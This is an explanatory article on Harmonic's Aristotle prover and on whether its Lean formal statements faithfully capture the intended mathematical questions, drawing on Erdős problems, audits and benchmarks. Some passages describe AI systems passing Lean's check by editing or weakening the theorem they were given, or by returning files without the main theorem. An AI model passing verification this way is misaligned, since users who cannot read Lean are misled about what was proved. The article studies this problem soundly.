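# Harmonic's Aristotle and the faithful formalization of mathematical statements

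## What a checked Lean proof guarantees, and what makes a formal statement faithful

Aristotle is an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks every step. This is far stricter than review by a human referee, who can overlook a wrong step in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean checks the proof against a formal statement, which is the theorem as written in Lean together with every definition it depends on. It does not check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original question in English. The meaning can change during autoformalization, when an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into Lean.

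### What the kernel compares

Lean accepts or rejects proofs using a small program called the kernel. Lean's manual describes it as a minimal program that only checks proof terms, which are complete, explicit proofs in Lean's underlying logic. People and AI systems usually write tactics, short commands like "use induction on n", which Lean runs to build the proof term. A buggy tactic may build an invalid term, but the kernel then rejects it, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the AI system that chose them.

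*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes the decisive step as determining whether something a user presents as a proof of P is one. Both P and the candidate proof are Lean code. If the file includes the English sentence that P is meant to formalize, it is in a comment, which the kernel never receives.

Most Lean mathematics builds on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* reports about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, and 770 contributors. A formal statement about matrices or prime numbers uses Mathlib's definitions of those terms, so its meaning depends on those definitions as well as on its own text.

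Lean also has axioms, which are assumptions it accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, which Lean's *Axioms* lists. One supplies an element of any nonempty collection, one makes logically equivalent propositions equal, and one makes related objects equal once a construction has grouped them together. Users can add their own axioms, but a false one can let Lean prove false statements such as 2 = 5. The placeholder `sorry` stands in for a proof that nobody has written yet, using an axiom that can prove anything. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those that come in through other theorems, so a forgotten `sorry` is easy to find.

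If all of these checks pass, the reader knows that the formal statement follows from Lean's logic and three standard axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, states explicitly that this does not make it the intended statement. The manual's strictest procedure uses a tool named comparator, which takes a trusted file containing the statement and confirms that a submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions. Even then, one of the remaining assumptions the manual lists is that the trusted file contains no human error.

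### Translating a statement and translating a proof

The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* separate two tasks that are both called autoformalization. Statement autoformalization turns an English claim into a formal statement, and the hard part is getting the meaning right. Proof autoformalization takes a formal statement as fixed, and the hard part is finding a proof that the kernel accepts.

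*ProofFlow* (2025) and *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) argue that a formal proof should follow the written argument as well as prove the statement. Both object that searching for any tactics that complete the proof tends to lose that argument.

A formalization can have a faithful statement and an unfaithful proof, or the reverse. Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even, with this written proof: "Both numbers have the form 2k + 1, so their sum is 4k + 2, which is even." The proof uses the same k for both numbers, so it covers only a number added to itself. Lean can prove the full claim by using two letters, (2k + 1) + (2m + 1) = 2(k + m + 1). The formal statement is then faithful and proved, but its proof is not a translation of the written one. If a translator instead follows the written argument line by line to prove "for every odd n, n + n is even", the proof is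 faithful but the statement covers only a special case of the claim. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) accordingly uses separate AI judges to score the statement and the proof.

A user who wants to know whether a conjecture is true needs a faithful formal statement and any proof of it that Lean accepts. If they want to know whether their own written proof works, the formal proof must also follow the same argument.

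### Faithful to which source

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, call a formal statement faithful if it expresses the same mathematical claim as the informal input. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, treat this as a condition of its own, alongside acceptance by the proof assistant, and count an output as correct only when both hold. They also break correctness into parts that someone can check one at a time:

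- every symbol stands for a concept in the source or a library definition;
- each formal statement matches its source sentence;
- every claim in the source appears somewhere in the formalization;
- the conclusion follows from the stated premises and steps.

The first three concern meaning. All of them require a source to compare with. A mathematical question often exists in several versions: the words its author published, the wording on a problem page, and the question the author had in mind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean led from Google DeepMind, documents cases where these differ.

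Problem 128 on a website that catalogues the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems omitted the word "induced". Erdős wrote "induced subgraph" in a 1993 paper, meaning some points of a network together with every link between them. The website wrote only "subgraph", which also allows links to be removed and makes the problem trivial. A formal statement using plain subgraphs would be faithful to the website's version of the problem but not to Erdős's.

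A formal statement can match a problem's wording but miss its intended meaning, as happened with a problem from Ben Green's list of open questions. Given two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, the question is whether some sum of a member of A and a member of B must be composite, that is, a product of smaller whole numbers. Green meant the question for sufficiently large N but left that implicit, and an early formal version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N = 1, both sets are {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so that version is false for a reason unrelated to Green's question.

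Because of such cases, researchers do not all count errors in the same way. *Formal Conjectures* defines a misformalization as a formal statement that fails to capture the intended one, so an exact rendering of a badly worded problem counts as a misformalization. It sorts misformalizations by whether the error arose in the translation, in an accurate source that leaves details out, or in a source that does not express what its author meant. Zhang and colleagues work from 227 textbook statements, keep the books' imprecisions, and flag 18 statements that are false as written or lost context during extraction. When an output fails on a defective statement, they do not automatically blame the translator. Both conventions are reasonable, but a count of misformalizations is hard to interpret without knowing which source the formal statements were compared with. A misformalization is therefore best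 defined relative to a named source, as a formal statement that Lean accepts as well formed but that is not faithful to that source.

### What a proof of the wrong statement still settles

An unfaithful formal statement can still be useful. Let S be the intended claim and F the formal one. *FormalRx* (2026), a system for diagnosing errors in autoformalized statements, uses an AI judge to check whether proving either one would automatically prove the other. Sometimes the implication holds in only one direction. If F implies S, a Lean proof of F also proves S. If S implies F, a Lean disproof of F also disproves S.

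| Relation of F to S | If Lean proves F | If Lean disproves F |
|---|---|---|
| F is equivalent to S | S is true | S is false |
| F is stronger (F implies S, but not the reverse) | S is true | S remains open |
| F is weaker (S implies F, but not the reverse) | S remains open | S is false |
| F is vacuous (nothing satisfies its hypotheses) | S remains open | Cannot happen, since F is true |
| F concerns something else | S remains open | S remains open |

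The early version of Green's problem, read as a claim that a composite sum always exists, was stronger than the intended one. A proof of the early version would therefore have settled the intended question, but refuting it at N = 1 did not.

An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, because the theorem then covers fewer cases. Leaving out part of the conclusion also makes it weaker. Leaving out a hypothesis makes it stronger and quite often false.

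Any two proved theorems are equivalent in the trivial sense that each implies the other. Given 2 + 2 = 4, for example, one can prove Pythagoras's theorem by ignoring that fact. Faithfulness requires an equivalence that follows from what the two statements mean. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues therefore look for Lean proofs of the implication in both directions and check that each proof uses the statement it starts from.

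### A worked example: subtraction

Consider the sentence "for all natural numbers a and b, a − b is at least 0". As most people would read it, it is false, since 2 − 5 = −3. The obvious translation into Lean is

`∀ a b : ℕ, a - b ≥ 0`

where ℕ is the type of natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* defines subtraction on this type so that it stops at 0, and gives 8 − 20 = 0 as an example. So in Lean 2 − 5 is 0, every natural number is at least 0, and the statement is trivially true. The kernel is right to accept a proof of it. The English sentence is still false. A faithful version carries out the subtraction in the integers, ℤ:

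`∀ a b : ℕ, (a : ℤ) - (b : ℤ) ≥ 0`

Lean can disprove this one with a = 2 and b = 5.

The same convention can also turn a true claim into a false one. In ordinary arithmetic, (a − b) + b = a always holds. With Lean's natural numbers and a = 2, b = 5, the left side is (2 − 5) + 5 = 0 + 5 = 5, which is not 2. A Lean disproof would be correct, but it would not be evidence against the ordinary rule. Stating the claim over the integers fixes it. Adding the hypothesis b ≤ a also works if the source only meant that case.

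On the Lean community's chat forum, Ozols (2024) described using an automatic tactic to prove that a − N·((a + b)/N) is at least 0 for natural numbers, and noticed that N = 1 and b = 1 seemed to give −1 ≥ 0. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that this is a common beginner's "gotcha".

Other ways of changing a statement without any complaint from Lean include these:

- Division by zero. Mathlib sets x/0 = 0 for real numbers, so "some real x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false on paper and true in Lean, with x = 0. The convention has a practical purpose: (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c then holds with no side condition, which Buzzard, in the forum's Zulip Chat Archive (2023), calls the canonical example.
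- Contradictory hypotheses. "If p is prime and p = 4, then p is odd" is provable, because no such p exists. The example comes from *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.
- Swapped quantifiers. "For every number there is a larger one" is true, and "there is a number larger than every number" is false.
- A dropped clause. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) lists "if and only if" claims of which the formal version keeps one direction. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a review of a benchmark of competition problems, describes goals that cover only non-negative real numbers where the original covers all of them.

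The change can also be in a definition, where a reader of the theorem will not see it. *Formal Conjectures* once had a definition of "all coefficients of this polynomial are odd" that required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. The coefficients beyond a polynomial's highest power are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Any theorem that took it as a hypothesis would have been vacuous. The corrected definition covers only the coefficients up to the highest power.

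Sometimes even experts disagree about whether a translation has changed a statement's meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested an AI agent by having it translate the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. The translation looks word-for-word, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis and does not contain the identity. In the textbook, the invertibility of the matrices was an unstated assumption. Three human reviewers graded the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

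### Faults that are not misformalization

An error in the source is a fault in the informal statement itself. The text of Erdős problem 728 left out an upper bound, which made the literal question trivial. An exact translation of that text is faithful to the words, but a Lean proof of it will correctly answer a different question from the one intended. Such answers can still help correct the source. Attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 showed that it needed several extra hypotheses, which the informal version now includes.

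An informal proof can have a gap even when the theorem is true and its formal statement is faithful, as with the two odd numbers above. Automated search can prove the theorem another way and never reveal the gap. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* argues for translating proofs sentence by sentence partly because the translation then fails at the step with the gap.

If a bug in the kernel makes it accept an invalid proof, even the formal statement lacks support. The usual protection is to run several independently written kernels, which comparator can do. Extra kernels don't protect against misformalization, however. Every correct kernel will accept the proof that a − b is at least 0 for natural numbers, but this is the wrong theorem for someone who meant ordinary subtraction.

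## What Harmonic claims for Aristotle, and how the system handles statements

In its July 2025 launch release, Harmonic called Aristotle "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". A hallucination is something false that a language model presents as fact. Harmonic did not limit the claim to any subject, and it contrasted Aristotle with "language-based AI prone to hallucinations". In the company description at the end, Harmonic promised technology that "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations", a phrase from an earlier release. Tudor Achim, the chief executive, made a narrower claim to TechCrunch. According to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*, he said the guarantee holds within the domains Aristotle supports, meaning quantitative reasoning.

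Harmonic announced at the same time that Aristotle had solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. In the blog post *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, the company wrote that the proofs "critically did not require human checking since they were formally verified". It argued that AI tools increasingly leave their users checking AI output, and that Aristotle is designed to avoid this. The Aristotle app showed each solution in English beside the Lean code. But Lean checks only the code, and a user who can't read Lean has to rely on the English.

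Harmonic now words its claims differently. On Aristotle's sign-up page, *The AI agent that proves software correct*, it promises "Every output backed by a machine-checked proof". The phrase "hallucination-free" doesn't appear there or on the company page, *Building the world's most advanced reasoning engine*. On a third page, *Aristotle*, Harmonic writes that "a result never rests on the AI being right", because Lean checks every step. A diagram on that page shows how a user's program gets into Lean. A compiler labelled "Fixed" translates the code and any assertions in it. If the user describes a property in plain English instead, Aristotle writes the theorem, a step labelled "AI", so the result depends on the AI having written the right theorem.

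### Where the formal statements come from

Achim, Best, Bietti and colleagues (2025), in *Aristotle*, the technical report that Harmonic released in October 2025, describe the version that solved the olympiad problems. It has three parts:

- a proof search that fills in missing proofs in Lean code;
- an informal reasoning system that writes proofs in English, breaks them into lemmas (smaller results on the way to the main one) and translates the lemmas into Lean;
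- a solver for plane geometry, which works outside Lean.

In *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a February 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Achim said that the system now looks quite different.

Harmonic's staff translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and the report emphasizes that this was the only translation people did. Some of the problems ask for an unknown value. Problem 3, for example, asks for the smallest constant c for which a certain bound holds. A language model with basic programming tools therefore proposed candidate answers first, and the answer, 4, became part of the theorem. If the bound holds with c = 4, it also holds with c = 5, so a formal statement that left out "smallest" would accept a wrong answer.

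A Harmonic employee described this work on Hacker News in January 2026, in a thread started by cod1r, *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*. Posting as maxwells-daemon, the employee wrote that for announcements such as the olympiad, staff formalize the statements by hand and "inspect the proofs carefully" to make sure they capture the full spirit of the problem. So the launch claim about human checking is right about the steps of the proofs, but people still had to make sure that Aristotle was proving the olympiad's problems.

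The lemmas did not receive this human attention. A language model writes an informal proof, restructures it as a sequence of short lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. It then uses Lean's error messages to correct its code. If a round of search fails to prove the main theorem, the model keeps the lemmas that Aristotle proved, adds new ones and tries again. Achim and colleagues call the process noisy and acknowledge that errors in the lemma statements typically remain after correction.

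Mistranslated lemmas do little harm. Aristotle may fail to prove one, or may prove it and find no use for it. The main proof can use a lemma only as formally stated, so a mistranslation wastes computing time but can't get a false theorem accepted. The main theorem lacks this protection because nothing further depends on it, so its proof can still go through if its statement is mistranslated.

Harmonic also needed far more statements for training than people could translate. Its software drafts a formal version of each statement, judges the draft using signals from Lean, and corrects it. Lean's signals can show that code is well formed, but Achim and colleagues don't explain how the judging step assesses meaning. Where the dataset includes a written proof, a judge model also predicts whether Aristotle's formal proof is faithful to it, and Harmonic removes proofs judged unfaithful from the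 training data. Achim and colleagues give no error rate for this filter and describe no similar check on the statement of a theorem that Aristotle proves for a user.

Users can write a problem in English and have Aristotle translate it into a formal statement. Harmonic announced a natural-language interface in July 2024, with a 2001 olympiad problem as the worked example. The prompt in that example already includes the formal statement, along with the problem and a proof in English, so it demonstrates proof autoformalization but doesn't show how well Aristotle translates statements.

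### Which errors the proof search can expose

The search starts from Lean code with `sorry` wherever a proof is missing. A language model suggests tactics for the remaining goals and estimates how promising each resulting position is. For the olympiad, Harmonic used a model with over 200 billion parameters. Lean runs each suggested tactic. When a tactic splits a goal into several cases, Aristotle has to prove all of them, so it starts with the one that looks hardest. If the problem remains unsolved, Harmonic can retrain the model on the search attempts so far. Once the search finds a proof, the software writes it to a self-contained file and reruns Lean to check for kernel errors and list the axioms.

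For any single goal, the search can also try to prove the negation. Harmonic added this to abandon hopeless goals early and to disprove false statements, but it also catches some misformalizations. The subtraction examples from the previous section show one it can catch and one it misses. With Lean's natural numbers, the true rule (a − b) + b = a becomes false, so Aristotle can disprove it and the user learns that something is wrong. The false claim that a − b is at least 0 becomes true, so Aristotle will prove it and the user gets no warning.

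In general, the search can expose a formal statement that is false, for example because a hypothesis is missing. If the statement is true but too weak, vacuous or about something else, the search will only find an easy proof, which doesn't expose the mistake.

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of 189 specifications in a code benchmark and disproved 23. It notes that a disproof may mean that either the program or its specification is wrong.

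In one project listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Aristotle proved 111 lemmas and found counterexamples to 28 false conjectures. The project's human lead, Vasily Ilin, still audited the critical definitions, which a search for counterexamples can't do.

For some of the remaining errors, the employee in cod1r's thread offered the rule of thumb that if you expect a problem to be hard and the proof is very short, you have probably missed something. This helps catch statements that are accidentally trivial, but it is less useful when the formal statement omits one clause of the theorem and is still hard to prove.

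### The bad statements Harmonic found

Harmonic found misformalizations before it had a product, in MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 problems from mathematics competitions and from high-school and undergraduate courses. It started from a version descended from an earlier repair by Facebook's researchers, and still found "many incorrect formalizations". Several theorems had become trivial in Lean, which can inflate a system's score, or impossible, which can lower it. Harmonic published its corrected version, paired each formal statement with an accurate English one, and asked others to report any remaining mistakes.

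Lean also did not check everything behind Harmonic's early scores on this benchmark. In its first post, Harmonic wrote that models capable of formal reasoning would produce output "guaranteed to be correct". Aristotle then scored 63% with Lean alone and 83% when outside computer algebra software could settle simple subproblems. Harmonic trusted the software's results without checking them in Lean.

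During development, Harmonic also ran Aristotle on a few chapters of a Lean version of the mathematician Terence Tao's textbook on real analysis. Aristotle found four exercises that were false as written, and the textbook's repository now has corrections. According to Achim and colleagues, Aristotle gave an explicit counterexample for each:

- One exercise says that a function has slope L at a point exactly when a straight line of slope L approximates it well nearby. The Lean version required the error to be strictly less than a small multiple of the distance from the point. At the point itself both are 0, and 0 < 0 is false. The function that is 0 everywhere is a counterexample. With ≤ in place of <, the statement is true.
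- Another gave the derivative of (x − 2)/(x − 1) as 1/(x − 1)² for every real x. On paper, a reader would exclude x = 1, where the function is undefined. Lean sets division by zero to 0, so the exercise also claimed that the derivative at x = 1 is 0, which is false.
- A third claimed that 3 is not an isolated point of the set made up of the numbers between 1 and 2 together with 3. It is isolated, since no other member of the set lies within 1/2 of it.
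- The last claimed that the least upper bound of any bounded set has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. This fails for the empty set, which has no members.

People wrote these statements, so translating by hand does not guarantee a faithful result. All four were also false, and a search for a disproof can find that kind of error. Aristotle proved every other exercise it received, which Achim and colleagues describe as validating significant parts of the textbook. That description is too strong if it means that the exercises are faithful to the book, because Aristotle could easily have proved an exercise that had accidentally lost half its conclusion.

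In two exercises, Aristotle's proof did not use one of the hypotheses. An unused hypothesis can be a sign that the statement is weaker than it needs to be, although textbook authors sometimes include an unnecessary one on purpose.

### Problem 4 of the olympiad

Lean was more help with a mistake in Aristotle's own reasoning. Problem 4 concerns infinite sequences in which each number is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before. According to Aristotle's English draft, such a sequence becomes strictly decreasing once a number is smaller than its predecessor, and an infinite sequence of positive whole numbers can be strictly decreasing only if it eventually becomes constant. But a constant sequence is not strictly decreasing. Achim and colleagues explain that the draft used "decreasing" for three kinds of sequence: those that always go down, those that never go up, and those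 that go down at some point.

A tired human referee might well let this through, since the argument sounds plausible and its conclusion is right. While turning the draft into Lean, Aristotle kept the main idea and filled the gaps until the whole proof checked. The English comments in the final file follow the repaired code, so Achim and colleagues present them as a corrected informal account. (Lean does not check the comments.)

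This is a good example of what formal verification adds to a language model, but it depended on a formal statement that people had already written. Aristotle could change its argument without changing the problem. If it had also been translating the problem, the same confusion about "decreasing" could have ended up in the theorem, and Lean would not necessarily have rejected it.

### What Harmonic's people concede

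Vlad Tenev, Harmonic's co-founder and executive chairman, told The Cognitive Revolution that Lean makes it unnecessary to check a proof manually, provided that the kernel has no bug and that nothing is wrong with "how you've set up the statement". He added that amateurs could now solve open problems without first interesting an expert, because the Lean certificate would be enough. But amateurs are also the people most likely to need help checking the statement. A professional who reads Lean can compare a short theorem with the original problem, often in a few minutes, whereas an amateur may have to trust the translation into Lean.

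Tenev also said that, to his knowledge, no competitor's autoformalization was as good as Aristotle's, but he gave no figures. He saw another strength in Aristotle's ability to build theories and structures that Mathlib lacks. This is useful for research, but if the main theorem uses the new definitions, someone has to check them too, and they have not had the years of use that Mathlib's have.

The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had asked Aristotle to prove that "all is love". Aristotle rejected it as a philosophical statement outside Lean's scope. Tenev replied that the first version would have built a theory for the claim and given "a correct proof that it's probably true". He said the newer restrictions were meant to steer users towards tasks where Aristotle is most valuable.

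If `IsLove x` is defined to be true for every x, Lean will accept a one-line proof that everything is love. The proof is correct, but it only restates the definition. The same defect can occur in a theory with 50 reasonable-looking definitions, where it is much harder to notice.

Achim's concession was about the language models. He said in the same interview that "seeking fundamentally hallucination-free LLMs doesn't really make much sense", because hallucinations let a model explore ideas that nobody has written down. His solution is to pair the models with a system that can verify the result. He also said the proof search and the informal reasoning system are both language models, and the informal one makes "enormous quantities of mistakes". This is hard to reconcile with the launch release, which set Aristotle apart from language-based AI. At the end of the interview, he still described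 using Aristotle as an experience "where the output is always correct".

The employee in cod1r's thread was more careful, writing that there is no doubt about a proof once it is in Lean, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly". Another user asked how anyone verifies that assumption. The employee replied that staff write the statements and inspect the proofs, as described above.

By Achim's own account, the models inside Aristotle hallucinate, so "hallucination-free" applies only to the finished proofs, and in a limited sense. If the final check passes with only the standard axioms, the formal statement follows from them, whatever mistakes the models made along the way. This doesn't guarantee that Aristotle will answer a customer's question correctly, which is what matters most to the customer. Harmonic came close to that guarantee at the olympiad by having people write and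 inspect the formal statements. Someone who types a question in English and can't read Lean relies on Aristotle's translation, and neither the technical report nor Tenev says how often it is faithful.

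## When Aristotle proved a different theorem, and how often it happens

The evidence on how often Aristotle's formal statements are faithful comes from people outside Harmonic. Mathematicians have examined single results closely, and researchers have run Aristotle on dozens or hundreds of problems. The best-known single result is Erdős problem 124, where the formal statement matched something Erdős had written but did not capture his harder question.

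### Erdős problem 124

The problem concerns numbers whose digits in some base are all 0 or 1. In base 3 these are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12 and so on (4 is written 11 in base 3, and 12 is written 110). Given several bases, Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written by adding one such number from each base, provided that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1.

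The simplest example uses base 3 twice, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The number 5, for instance, is 4 + 1, and both parts use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3. Every other number can be split this way too, because a digit 2 can be written as 1 + 1. Erdős asked about different bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, whose fractions 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 also add up to 1. The current Lean version, on Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* page, covers every finite set of different bases that are at least 3 and meet the condition on the fractions.

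On November 30, 2025, Nguyễn (2025) wrote in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on the Lean community's forum, that Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 "all by itself". The mathematician Boris Alexeev had given Aristotle the problem, and it found a proof within hours. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right before everyone got excited. He thought there might be an issue with DeepMind's version and noted that the proof was very short.

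Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, then confirmed in Nguyễn's thread that this was a correct proof of a question Erdős had asked "in at least one source". But Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had solved the easier one.

The harder version comes from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996). A number with only the digits 0 and 1 is a sum of different powers of its base, which can include 1, the base to the power 0. The harder version allows only powers from some exponent k ≥ 1 upwards, so 1 is never available. It also requires that no factor greater than 1 divides all the bases, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Erdős stated the problem in three papers, two of which, both collections from 1997, omit the restriction on the powers.

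Without it, the problem follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Suppose a list of whole numbers starts with 1 and increases, and each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it. Then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once. The powers of 2 are a familiar example, where 8 is 1 more than 1 + 2 + 4.

For problem 124, the powers of all the bases go into one list in increasing order. If x is the next entry, then for each base d the list so far contains 1, d, d², …, d^(m−1) for some m, and the next power, d^m, is at least x. These listed powers add up to (d^m − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the total is at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier entries, as the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the argument fails at the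 first entry, which is then at least 3.

Bloom said that the solved version was at the level of a competition problem and might have appeared in a competition, and so in Aristotle's training data. He doubted that anyone had seriously tried it in the 30 years it was open, and said that he hadn't. He also wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the question in 1997, but called this pure speculation. Terence Tao placed the result in a new category of low-hanging fruit, made up of problems that are unexpectedly easy because of a technical flaw in their description.

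The formal statement was therefore faithful to the 1997 wording but too weak for the 1996 question, which Aristotle's proof does not answer. Google DeepMind now lists the two as separate theorems and credits the proof of the 1997 version to Alexeev "using Aristotle". People who knew the papers found the difference, which no check inside Lean could have revealed.

### Problems 480, 367 and 728

John Baez, a mathematical physicist, has reported a cruder failure with problem 480, where a trivial proof exploited an error in the formalization. That error was in the Lean code, whereas the one in problem 124 was already in Erdős's own text. For problem 367, Alexeev guarded against such errors by writing the final formal statement by hand and leaving the proof to Aristotle.

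People noticed the difficulty with problem 728 in time to do something about it. The problem asks how large a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. As written, it has an easy answer, because when b = n the two products are equal and a + b − n is just a, which can be as large as anyone likes. Erdős presumably meant to exclude such cases, but it was unclear how.

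*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the statement changed. On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof from Aristotle, based on an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof resolved one reading of the problem. Participants on the website's forum discussed what Erdős had intended and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to the version they had settled on. The answer was yes, and on January 6 Aristotle produced a formal proof.

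In the final theorem, a and b must both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for any chosen ε between 0 and 1/2, which rules out b = n. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂, there are infinitely many such solutions with a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

Sothanaphan describes 728 as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI on its own, although Aristotle's proof for 124 came five weeks earlier. The kernel had accepted both the partial result of January 4 and the final one, and forum participants decided which of them answered the question. They could do this because the problem was public and several experts cared about it, which won't be true of most questions people give Aristotle.

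### Rivin's 823 problems

Famous problems are also weak evidence of how often such mismatches occur. Igor Rivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, ran Aristotle on 823 problems from George Pólya and Gábor Szegő's classic *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. For 97.6% of them it returned a complete proof that Lean accepted, but only 67.3% of the formalizations had the right meaning. If both percentages cover all 823 problems, Aristotle returned roughly 250 to 270 checked proofs that did not answer the problem.

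In one of these problems, the task is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, placed in either pan of a balance, can balance an object of any whole-number weight in exactly one way. For an object of weight 5, for example, the 9 goes in the opposite pan and the 3 and the 1 go beside the object. Aristotle proved that there is always a way but left out the claim that it is unique. The result is still a theorem with a valid proof, so a user could easily overlook the omission.

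In Rivin's other two examples, Aristotle proved no main theorem at all. One problem concerns the number of solutions of ax + by = n, and Aristotle's code broke off before it reached the main theorem. In the other, Aristotle proved useful lemmas about an identity and mentioned the identity in its documentation, but never stated it as a theorem. A file that contains only finished lemmas has no `sorry` in it, so it can still pass as complete. Rivin sums up the failures by saying that about a third of the time Aristotle proves "a different theorem than the one asked for", but doesn't say how often the theorem was altered and how often it was missing. The difference matters to a user, who will notice a missing theorem much sooner than a missing clause.

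Rivin also does not say whether a person or an AI model judged the meaning. Three days earlier, *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (Rivin, 2026) had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge for 317 problems from the same collection, in a test that did not include Aristotle. An AI model probably judged the larger test as well.

The earlier test shows how much the counting rules can affect a score. Of the 317 problems, 64 had corrupted text, mostly because scanning had paired a problem with the wrong solution, and another 31 lacked verdicts. Rivin excluded both groups but counted missing outputs as failures. Technical failures meant that 122 of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never arrived, so it scored 38.3%, with 85 correct out of 222. It was right on 85 of the 100 answers that did arrive, close to the 85.2% that Rivin reports for it in the larger test. The larger test therefore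 probably excludes missing outputs, but Rivin doesn't say so, or explain what happened to corrupted problems.

Rivin also has a rival product, which is a reason for caution about the comparison. The post promotes an online service that writes formal statements and proofs, and gives its accuracy as 97.4%. If the service was tested on the same 823 problems with the same judge, that high score means corrupted text can explain only a small part of Aristotle's failures.

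Two months earlier, the same project's *From 2.8% to 100%* (2026) reported that Aristotle had "verified" all 80 problems submitted to it. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 first drafted the Lean statements, and Aristotle repaired and proved them. In the worked example, a formula for the real part of a product of complex numbers, the draft used names that Mathlib did not recognize. Aristotle replaced them and found a three-line proof. The repair was harmless, but it shows that Aristotle may edit the theorem it has to prove. The 100% counts proofs that Lean accepted, without checking whether the statements had the intended meaning, so it corresponds to the later 97.6%, not the 67.3%.

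### What human reviewers found

The best evidence on Aristotle's translations is a human audit. Zhang and colleagues gave it 60 statements, drawn at random from their 227 textbook statements, and asked it to formalize each one without proving it. Aristotle returned 59. Three reviewers graded each from 0 to 10 without seeing the AI judges' verdicts, and a grade of 9 or more counted as faithful.

Lean rejected six of the 59 statements as ill-formed code. Of the 53 that compiled, most reviewers judged 47 faithful and 6 unfaithful. So about one in nine of the statements that Lean accepted was a misformalization, and Lean would have given the user no warning about any of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 23%.

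The reviewers sometimes made mistakes. In one case, Aristotle expressed the convergence of a series with a Mathlib definition that, for real numbers, also requires absolute convergence (the series must still converge when every term is replaced by its absolute value). The textbook did not assume this, so the formal theorem covered fewer series. Two of the three reviewers and both AI judges accepted the translation, and only a later check in Lean exposed the error. In another case, the reviewers rejected a translation because it did not say that a certain map was a homomorphism (a map that respects multiplication), although Mathlib's type for the map already guarantees that.

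Zhang and colleagues tested their own agent, built on GPT-5.2, on all 227 statements. Its output compiled for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges both accepted it as faithful for only 57.7%. People reviewed all 67 outputs that compiled but were rejected, and agreed that 54 were unfaithful but judged the other 13 faithful.

One confirmed error concerned a theorem about when a complex function g has a logarithm. Part of the condition is that g turns every loop in its domain into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing 0. The agent's version required only that some shrinkable loop exist. A loop that stays at one point is always shrinkable, so this part of the condition was always true.

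Zhang and colleagues also switched the agent's tools on and off to find out where such errors come from. Without tools, 54 outputs compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. When the agent could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback from Lean nearly tripled the number of accepted statements, but it also raised the number that compiled and failed on meaning from 9 to 76. Across the settings with feedback, the judges accepted 82.9% of outputs that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Longer runs probably involve harder statements, which would explain part of the drop, but an agent can also satisfy Lean by changing the theorem. Aristotle also uses Lean's errors to repair its code, so it carries the same risk, though nobody has run this experiment on it.

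Newer models do much better on this material. One-shot translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each. Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 rejections, so Opus was partly reviewing its own work. The two reviewers found only 4 translation errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge.

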